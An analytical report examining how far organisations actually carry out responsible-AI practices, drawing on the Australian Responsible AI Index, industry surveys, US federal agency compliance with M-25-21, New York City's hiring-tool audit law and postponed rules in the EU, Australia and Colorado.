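Credit for plans raises real organisations' scores too. The average "implementing" organisation had implemented only about 41% of the practices, and plans supplied roughly 16 of its 57 points. Across the whole sample, plans account for about 11 of the 43 points. A planned appeal process doesn't help an applicant whom the ranking tool has already rejected. Crediting plans still makes some sense in an index meant to track progress, because an organisation with a budget and a timetable is probably ahead of one that has never thought about AI.

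The average score fell by one point from 2024, while the "leading" group grew from 8% to 12%. The 95% interval for that growth runs from about zero to 8 percentage points, so some or all of it may be due to chance.

### Agreeing, feeling confident and acting

Fifth Quadrant also asked whether people agreed with eight statements about their organisation, one for each of Australia's AI ethics principles. Between 76% and 84% agreed with each statement. The average was 80%, compared with 32% for the practices.

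Some of this gap is expected, because agreeing that "our AI systems are designed to be safe" doesn't commit an organisation to any specific practice. But there is also a gap for a more specific statement. About four in five respondents agreed that their organisation had a timely process for people to challenge its AI systems or their results, yet only 36% said they had set up a formal process for challenging AI decisions. A small firm might reasonably count letting customers ring the manager as a process, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since more than half the organisations in the sample had at least 250 employees.

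Respondents were also more confident in their organisations than their reported practices justified. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), 58% rated their organisation at 8 or more out of 10 for human oversight, but only 23% had carried out a related practice. This 35-point gap was the largest in the survey.

The size of that gap depends on which practice is compared. The 23% refers to special controls for systems that learn or act autonomously, and many organisations may not have such systems. If the comparison used the 37% that had made it possible for people to intervene, the gap would be 21 points. The summary also gives a gap of 33 points for testing and monitoring, but the figures beside it (54% and 56% confident, 34% and 31% acting) give about 23. Overconfidence is still the best explanation for the general pattern, since even the "emerging"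 organisations, with four or five practices each, rated their ability to build responsible AI above 6 out of 10.

### Organisations with the most risky uses

An average over all organisations mixes those that use AI to draft emails with those that use it to rank job applicants. To separate them, Fifth Quadrant listed ten uses and technologies it considers high risk and scored each organisation by how many it had. The list differs from the EU AI Act's and contains computer vision, AI agents, robotics, predictive analytics, recruitment, legal and compliance work, employee performance, pricing based on past behaviour, product recommendations and personalised service.

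The table covers the 351 organisations that were already using AI.

| | Very low risk (88 organisations) | Low (94) | Moderate (82) | High (87) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for risky uses | 0–1.9 | 2–3.9 | 4–5.9 | 6 or more |
| Reviewed for bias | 30% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Assessed impacts | 19% | 29% | 33% | 51% |
| Tested regularly | 25% | 37% | 33% | 49% |
| Told the people concerned about AI | 39% | 34% | 43% | 52% |
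| Applied an AI-specific cybersecurity framework | 20% | 22% | 35% | 41% |
| Average Index score | 34 | 40 | 46 | 58 |

The executive summary presents this as evidence of mature risk management that lets organisations deploy complex uses safely. Most differences between the highest and lowest groups are too large to be due to chance. But the survey did not measure safety or show that organisations checked their risky systems.

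Fifth Quadrant asked whether each organisation had carried out a practice, not which of its AI uses the practice covered. A company that reviewed its product recommendations for bias but never looked at its recruitment tool would answer yes. Companies with more AI systems also have more chances to have checked at least one. Suppose every organisation has a 10% chance of reviewing any given use for bias. An organisation with one use would answer yes 10% of the time, while one with seven would answer yes 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% of the time. The second would look more careful, even though both are equally likely to review any given use.

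Organisation size probably contributes as well. Organisations with at least 1,000 employees carried out 16 practices on average, compared with 13 for those with 20 to 99. Big companies tend to have more AI and more compliance staff. The same person also answered both sets of questions, so someone inclined to tick boxes will report more uses and more practices.

The points are also a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. A clinic that uses AI only to read scans gets one point, for computer vision, and falls in the lowest group, even though a mistake there could kill someone. A retailer with personalised offers, product recommendations, variable prices, sales forecasts, a customer service agent and warehouse robots gets six points and falls in the highest group.

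Even in the highest group, about half of the organisations had not assessed impacts and about half did not test regularly. With 87 organisations, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points either way. The share of risky systems that were assessed or tested is probably lower than the share of organisations answering yes, since one check on any system was enough for a yes. The 2024 hospital survey handled this better by asking separately about "any" models and "all or most".

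### What researchers heard inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 people on average. Unlike a ticked box, an interview can reveal how people carry out a practice.

The review describes real progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as part of their work, and those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative, sometimes after an informal conversation at work. Since 2023, more companies have had specialist roles, internal policies and regular procedures for fairness testing. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, who reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing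 the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing different samples.

The old problems persist. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that people lacked the expertise or training for responsible AI work, and more than 120 mentioned that companies gave it lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 mentioned guidelines and tools that were too abstract to use. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies finding time for the work.

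Deng and colleagues also describe people doing the work badly without knowing it. Some ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. Others tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which often fails because other details, such as a career gap, can indicate a person's sex. All of them could truthfully say in a survey that they had reviewed their systems for bias.

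Only nine of the review's 161 studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives two conflicting figures for the share of studies that included people from the United States, about 80% and 38%, but on either count the United States is the largest group, followed by the United Kingdom. The review excluded studies that looked only at the public sector, and most participants built AI rather than bought it, so it reveals much more about software companies than about hospitals or benefits offices. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, although the critical findings suggest that this did not soften their conclusions.

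Organisations that have responsible AI procedures do not always follow them. In 2023, researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had templates, workflows and training for responsible AI (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*). Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings they observed. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

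This organisation would score well in most surveys, and a client reading the completed templates would find what it expected. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance, meaning that an organisation adopts the committees and documents but makes the same decisions as before. One case is not enough to establish how common this is, though many studies in the review contain similar complaints about box-ticking.

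### Other surveys, and who paid for them

The international surveys show policies spreading much faster than anything else. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Average maturity rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means an organisation is still integrating its practices and 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. The survey left out China.

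The share of organisations actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22%, while the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. This may be partly because inaccuracy harms the company that uses the system, while unfairness mainly harms other people. One of the report's highlights, that AI governance roles "grew 17%", overstates the progress on accountability. In the survey, the share of organisations that gave such roles the main responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%.

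The widest gap between policy and conduct appears in a survey that the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published in September. It covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

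Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, highlights another result, that 47% of respondents knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. Combined with the 98%, this means that at least 45% of the companies had a policy and still bypassed their own procedures. A company counts even if it did this only once, and the system may have been trivial. But companies are also most likely to skip checks on something important when a deadline is tight.

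Executives who answer surveys for their whole company may not know about every AI system in use, and they can hardly report on tests of systems that nobody registered. In a poll of technology companies that EY (2026) released in March, 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight.

Controls on AI agents have the lowest adoption figures. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics. Only 6% of respondents' organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, while 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. At least 35% therefore gave agents that authority without being able to do all three.

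Business leaders give more modest answers when asked about an outside check. Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior US business leaders for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that 78% of them lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. Nobody carried out the audits, and "lacked full confidence" includes people who thought they would probably pass.

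| Source | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Quadrant | 418 AI decision-makers in Australia | The National AI Centre sponsored it | The Centre promotes the practices |
| Stanford HAI | Business leaders in several regions | Stanford and McKinsey | McKinsey advises companies on AI |
| EY, September 2026 | 202 decision-makers at large US companies | EY | Sells AI governance and assurance services |
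| Grant Thornton | 950 senior US business leaders | Grant Thornton | Sells audit and advisory services |
| OECD's *Inside AI risk management* | 31 organisations that chose to report | The OECD, at the G7's request | Wants more organisations to report |

Firms that sell governance services benefit when their surveys reveal a gap, and they choose the questions. The executives who answer them have the opposite incentive, because they want their own organisations to look good. These biases may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. Executives' answers are more believable when they admit something embarrassing, such as bypassing their own rules, than when they report good practice.

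Organisations submitted the OECD's 31 reports between June and September 2026 under the voluntary Hiroshima code. Unlike the surveys, these reports let a customer or journalist compare an organisation's published answers with what it does. The 2026 form also asks organisations to describe how they carry out some of the practices they tick. Since the organisations volunteered, the reports cannot show how common any practice is in general.

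### Whether the practices reduce harm

Even an accurate count of practices would not show whether they protect anyone. The most direct claim that they do comes from the Stanford HAI survey, in which 25% of organisations said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. This is an impression, and most organisations had little to base it on, because only 8% reported any incident. In EY's September survey, 36% reported an incident with material negative effects. The two surveys covered different companies and probably counted different things, but a gap this wide suggests that many organisations lack a reliable count of their own incidents.

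Counting incidents can also make a good practice look harmful. Suppose the ranking tool causes 100 serious errors a year and the employer notices 10 of them. The employer then introduces proper monitoring, which cuts the errors to 60 and reveals 30 of them. It now records 30 incidents instead of 10, although 40 fewer people suffered harm. For the same reason, an employer that stops monitoring could report a steep fall in incidents.

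In an earlier survey of 975 executives, EY (2025) found that companies with real-time monitoring of AI were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. Monitoring may have helped, but it is at least as plausible that successful companies can afford to monitor, or that well-run companies do better at both. These results also don't show whether monitoring reduced harms such as the unfair rejection of job applicants.

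One result from EY's September survey comes closer to showing whether a practice has an effect. Of the companies that put AI systems through a formal assurance review before using them, 92% found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. If that is right, the reviews were not just symbolic. But companies may have chosen to review systems they already doubted, a "problem" could be as minor as a missing signature, and EY sells such reviews.

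Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, but so far they have been small. To get reluctant staff to think harder about harm, Nahar and colleagues used AI to write short, surprising stories about how the staff's own systems might hurt someone. In one story, maintenance software neglects the only lift that a disabled employee can use, because few people ride in it. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm. This shows that the way an organisation runs an impact assessment affects what people notice. The researchers did not measure whether anyone then changed a system, or whether the extra harms were likely to happen.

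Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments, but they selected studies of practitioners, so they could easily have missed evidence from clinics or other workplaces. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, one arrangement for combining AI with human readers detected more cancers. US workplaces with certified safety management had fewer injuries after certification. These results make it reasonable to expect some of the practices to help when organisations carry them out properly. They do not show that an organisation scoring 81 on the Australian Index harms fewer people than one scoring 16.

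A large organisation could test whether a practice prevents harm. For example, a benefits agency with 40 offices could introduce a new review procedure in 20 of them, chosen at random. A separate team would then recheck the same number of decisions in every office, without knowing which offices had changed. Because the team would check all offices equally thoroughly, the agency would not mistake better detection in the 20 offices for more harm. It would learn how many wrong refusals the procedure prevents, and could then extend it to the other 20 offices or drop it.

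## What happened when practices were made compulsory for high-stakes uses

The organisations in the 2025 Australian survey had carried out only about a third of the listed practices, and they were not required to do more. Some governments have tried to make practices compulsory for high-stakes uses. Where the rules took effect, some organisations complied, but others decided that the rules did not apply to them. Elsewhere, governments postponed or dropped the rules before they took effect.

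### The argument for binding minimums

An employer that tests its ranking tool properly has to pay for the test, and may then have to give up the tool. A competitor that skips the test saves the money, and rejected applicants can't tell which employer tested its tool. A binding minimum standard for testing removes the competitor's advantage. It also helps staff who want to run the test, because a legal duty is harder for an impatient manager to ignore than a recommendation.

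For the minimum to protect applicants, organisations must classify their uses honestly, do the required work and stop the uses that fail. If 100 tools would fail a proper test and each step goes right four times out of five, organisations would classify 80 as high-stakes, test 64 properly and stop using 51, leaving 49 in use. Outside checks are meant to raise all three rates, so the argument also depends on someone carrying them out.

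### Seven minimum practices for US agencies

M-25-21, the policy that Vought issued for US federal agencies on 3 April 2025, is unusual because it tells agencies to stop using a system if they have not done the work. They had a year to put seven practices in place for each high-impact use:

1. Test the system before using it. An agency that cannot see the code or data of a system it has bought must test it from outside, for example by sending it questions and checking the answers.
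2. Complete an impact assessment, and keep it up to date.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it, and assess them.
5. Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

After the deadline, an agency had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not follow the required practices, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The officer may waive a practice that would impede critical operations or increase the overall risk. Each waiver covers one system and requires a written risk assessment. The officer must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

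*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares M-25-21 with the 2024 memorandum it replaced, which additionally required agencies to give public notice of such systems, tell people about decisions that harmed them and offer a way to opt out. Langevin calls the new waiver more permissive, although the 2024 memorandum allowed waivers on nearly identical grounds. Under both memoranda, agencies largely police themselves. M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency simply for skipping a test.

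### What agencies reported at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the replies and updated inventories of the agencies it contacted in April 2026.

| Agency | What it reported or changed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; withdrew four others | Independent confirmation of the entries |
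| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices in place | Independent confirmation of the entries |
| NASA | One high-impact use, which it said had the proper safeguards | Finished monitoring procedures and an independent review |
| State | Two high-impact uses, with some practices in place | Any information about appeals |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact | An explanation to FedScoop |
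| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact | Some of the practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory | Any public account of compliance |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that a deadline can work. Its 90 uses include AI that helps staff review colonoscopies and breast examinations, where an error could delay a cancer diagnosis. The four uses it withdrew either returned to pre-deployment or ended. No comparable result from voluntary guidance has come to light. But a completed field shows only that someone entered an answer, and the department could have filled in all nine fields after a poor test.

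NASA told FedScoop that its system had the right safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring procedures as unfinished and the independent review as not done. As worded, M-25-21 required NASA to stop using the system or obtain a waiver. An outsider could spot the problem only because NASA had to publish the inventory.

The two uses that Energy relabelled were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building versions of it, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new label may well be right, because staff probably use an office assistant mostly for letters and summaries. But relabelling a use frees it from all seven practices without any change to the software, and the agency has less reason to check whether anyone starts using the assistant for decisions about people.

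Agencies rarely used waivers. The Department of Energy had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but it had already classified the tool as not high-impact, so no waiver was needed. Agencies probably find it more attractive to relabel a use as not high-impact, since a waiver covers only the practices it names and must be renewed each year.

### Classifying a use out of the rules

The government's combined inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses of AI, excluding those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. GovExec (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses. Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, many not yet deployed. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the high-impact share at 12%, compared with about 16% a year earlier under the old definitions.

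That fall is less suspicious than it looks, because NASA began to include research projects and went from 18 listed uses to 425, only one of which is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

A better reason for concern is that agencies decided 110 uses were not high-impact even though M-25-21 presumes they are, about one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the same reason, that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would be much easier to answer, but it would also cover many more uses, including some where the AI barely affects the decision, so agencies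 would need lighter requirements for those.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, made the exemption easier to use. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the office told agencies that AI for evaluating applicants is not high-impact in most cases, although M-25-21 includes federal employment decisions among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. The office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's review justifies the decision.

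The office said it wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. This is reasonable for job advertisements, since a poor draft does no harm if someone edits it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the advice on evaluating applicants. An agency could use a tool to summarise candidates and recommend some of them without having to test it, even though the tool would influence who gets the job.

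The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the reason for buying a ranking tool, which is to spare recruiters from reviewing most applications. Yet an agency that claims the exemption no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that could show whether anyone reviewed those applications.

Staff cuts make independent review even less likely. In October 2026, an information technology official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This is evidence from only one department, but an agency that relies on human review to avoid the minimum practices should at least have to count its reviewers.

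### What later audits found

The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April 2026. Its inspector general investigated and found an unlisted pilot that used AI to detect fraud in pandemic loans (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and its AI governance board had never met, so its count of zero was weak evidence that it had no such uses.

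The exemption for small pilots applies only if the chief AI officer has certified the pilot and tracks it centrally. If the inventory omits a pilot, outsiders cannot tell whether the officer has done so. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to find and list all its AI uses.

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first AI inventory until March 2026. Officials could not explain why there was no earlier one, citing missing documents and staff turnover. Neither reason suggests bad faith, and a small agency may lack the people to comply with a rule that a large one can follow. Langevin also expects this to happen under M-25-21. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules, so weak compliance predates this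 administration.

Publishing an inventory is also a limited check. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. According to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), 65 of them were either research projects or too sensitive to report publicly, so outsiders could examine fewer than half. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported in September that the service had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

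The most worrying gap may be at the Department of Homeland Security. Its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database, and a false match could lead officers to detain the wrong person. The department classifies the app as high-impact but had not published an updated AI inventory by the deadline. It had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though agencies had known the deadline for a year. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded in October that the department and its immigration enforcement agency still fell short of even minimal transparency standards.

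Inspectors general can demand documents and interview managers, which is how one of them found the loan pilot. Nobody could have found it by reading the public inventory. But inspectors general and GAO make recommendations and cannot switch a system off.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers private employers' use of automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" their judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

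Small differences in procedure therefore decide whether the law applies. Suppose an employer judges candidates by the tool's ranking, a written test and an interview, and never uses the ranking as a cut-off. The law applies if the ranking counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, even though a low ranking could still keep someone from getting the job. An employer whose recruiter never opens the 900 lowest-ranked applications should be covered, because it rejected those candidates on the ranking alone.

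An employer covered by the law must do three things:

- have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity every year;
- post a summary of the latest audit on its website;
- tell candidates beforehand that it will use the tool, and which qualities the tool assesses.

The employer must also tell candidates how to request another selection process, but it does not have to grant the request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested for the age discrimination alleged against Workday. The law also sets no minimum for the ratio between groups' selection rates, so an employer could publish an audit that shows a large disparity and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

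#### Why few audits do not prove that few employers complied

In late 2023, 155 students looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to comply, so low figures like these do not prove that employers ignore the law, although news coverage has treated them as proof. The 18 audits would mean that 60% of the employers covered by the law had published one if 30 used a covered tool, but only 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

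The researchers list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have done an audit but kept the results private, or posted them where the students did not look. It may also have sent its notices directly to applicants, which the law allows. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere, so the law changed what at least one employer did.

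The students searched only a few months after enforcement began, and a longer search found more audits, but still not many. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Over 98% of those 500 companies use software to track applicants. Such software often includes AI, but the law doesn't always apply to it, so comparing the two percentages doesn't give a compliance rate either.

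#### What the published audits are worth

In the audits that the students found, only nine of the 386 ratios fell below four-fifths, the usual warning level. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Some of the auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The highest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and the published audit could be evidence in it. Employers with good results don't face this risk, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

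Missing data can hide a disparity even in an honest audit. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 applicants, 400 of whom did not give their sex. Among the other 600, the tool selected 120 of 300 men and 105 of 300 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.875. If the tool also selected 90 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women among the missing 400, the true totals are 210 of 500 men and 155 of 500 women. The ratio is then 0.74, below the warning level. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make this much difference in real audits.

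They also found employers and auditors replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so nobody can check whether a tool has become less fair unless someone has saved a copy of the old one.

#### How the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited this enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had received very few complaints, but the auditors found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

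The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the audits' quality, independence and data, and how the companies had posted them. Several of these could come from one company, but the difference is still hard to explain unless the department's review was superficial.

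Both reviews also left out the worst offenders, employers that used a ranking tool but published no audit. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review can be used to estimate how common such employers are.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had the resources to do little more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, and promised better complaint handling and more thorough reviews. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody has complained about. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because an applicant who has received no notice has no reason to complain.

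*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the different duties that other US states have chosen. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Employers can't avoid this rule by giving the AI's output less weight, but somebody still has to detect the effect. Illinois employers must also tell employees about the AI, though the state has postponed the detailed rules on how. From October 2027 Connecticut will require a detailed notice but no audit, and its legislators removed a duty to explain the main reasons for a rejection.

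### Rules that governments postponed or dropped

The broadest rules for private deployers have not been tested at all.

| Place | What deployers would have had to do | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Meet the duties in Article 26 for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Australia | Follow ten mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings | None set | Government not pursuing them |
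| Colorado | Manage risks, assess impacts, give notice, explain and offer an appeal | 1 February 2026 | Replaced by a narrower law, due to start on 1 January 2027 |

#### The European Union

The EU postponed its high-risk rules shortly before they were due to start. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* stresses that the Act's basic approach has not changed and that most of the amendments concern deadlines and who supervises what.

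The main official reason for the delay was that companies should have the technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the standards are meant to turn legal requirements into workable processes. This is a good reason to give suppliers more time, because a company that has to make its tool "appropriately" accurate could spend heavily on tests and then find that the standard requires different ones.

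The lack of technical standards is a much weaker reason for giving employers more time than for giving it to suppliers. An employer doesn't need a standard to tell applicants about a ranking tool, keep its logs or appoint a competent person to oversee it. The EU could have started those duties on time and postponed only the ones that depend on standards. Employers do need instructions and logs from their suppliers, who would not yet have had to provide them, but this applies to only some of the duties.

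More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the package of changes that included the delay, calling it a rollback of digital rights. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, so the 16-month delay also extends this exemption to tools released during that time.

#### Australia

When the Australian government set aside its mandatory guardrails in December 2025, it argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, consumer protection and safety already apply to AI, and that it should add new rules only where those laws leave a gap. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended a pause for much the same reason. It was also concerned that premature rules would discourage investment.

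Ed Husic, who had proposed the guardrails as minister, favoured a single AI law so that the government would not have to amend one law after another as problems appeared.

Existing law covers an important part of the problem, since an Australian employer whose tool discriminates can already lose in court. But discrimination law does not require the employer to test the tool first, and a rejected applicant needs a reason to suspect discrimination before bringing a claim. The general statement required by the new privacy rule is unlikely to provide one. The government's approach would be more convincing if it had compared each guardrail with existing duties and shown which guardrails were redundant.

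#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law came closest to turning the whole set of practices into duties for private employers, lenders, insurers and hospitals. It would have required a risk management programme, an annual impact assessment, notice, an explanation of adverse decisions, and an appeal with human review where feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed it but worried about the burden on businesses. Companies objected to the cost and to definitions they considered vague.

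Colorado first moved the law's start date from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with one that keeps the notice, explanation and human review but drops the risk management programme and yearly assessment. The new law is cheaper for employers, and the remaining duties are easier for an applicant to use. But those duties mostly begin after the tool has rejected someone. The dropped duties might have found the fault earlier and so helped people who never appeal.

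#### The White House commitments

A new set of US commitments will not fill these gaps. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary and concern companies that develop AI or supply its chips. They do not apply to organisations that use AI, such as an employer that ranks applicants with a model or a benefits office that summarises claims with one, although an outside auditor might make a model safer for everyone who uses it.

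### Sectors where inspectors can enter

Bank examiners can enter the premises, read internal files and question staff without waiting for a customer to complain, so a bank cannot avoid scrutiny of its models by publishing nothing. US supervisors have published guidance since 2011, long before most AI rules, telling banks to keep an inventory of their models and have each one checked by people who did not build it. The guidance isn't binding law, but an examiner can ask to see the inventory and the results of the checks.

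Inspection does not guarantee that anyone fixes the problems found. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Although it was examined regularly, the bank had also changed the assumptions in one of its models to make a risk look smaller instead of reducing it. This resembles an agency relabelling a use to avoid the minimum practices.

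The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before sale and can inspect the factories that make them. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused within ten working days. These rules focus on the product and its maker, and they offer less protection when a hospital sets an alert threshold badly. They also apply only to products classified as medical devices, and Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without the agency's review.

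New York City could estimate compliance by visiting a random sample of employers, as long as its inspectors had the power to see which tools an employer uses and how much weight it gives them. Sending examiners to every employer with a ranking tool would cost far too much, because there are vastly more employers than banks. If inspectors visited 100 employers, found that 30 used a tool covered by the law and saw valid audits at ten of those, the estimated compliance rate would be about 33%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 53%. That range is wide, but three years of counting published audits have not produced a compliance rate.
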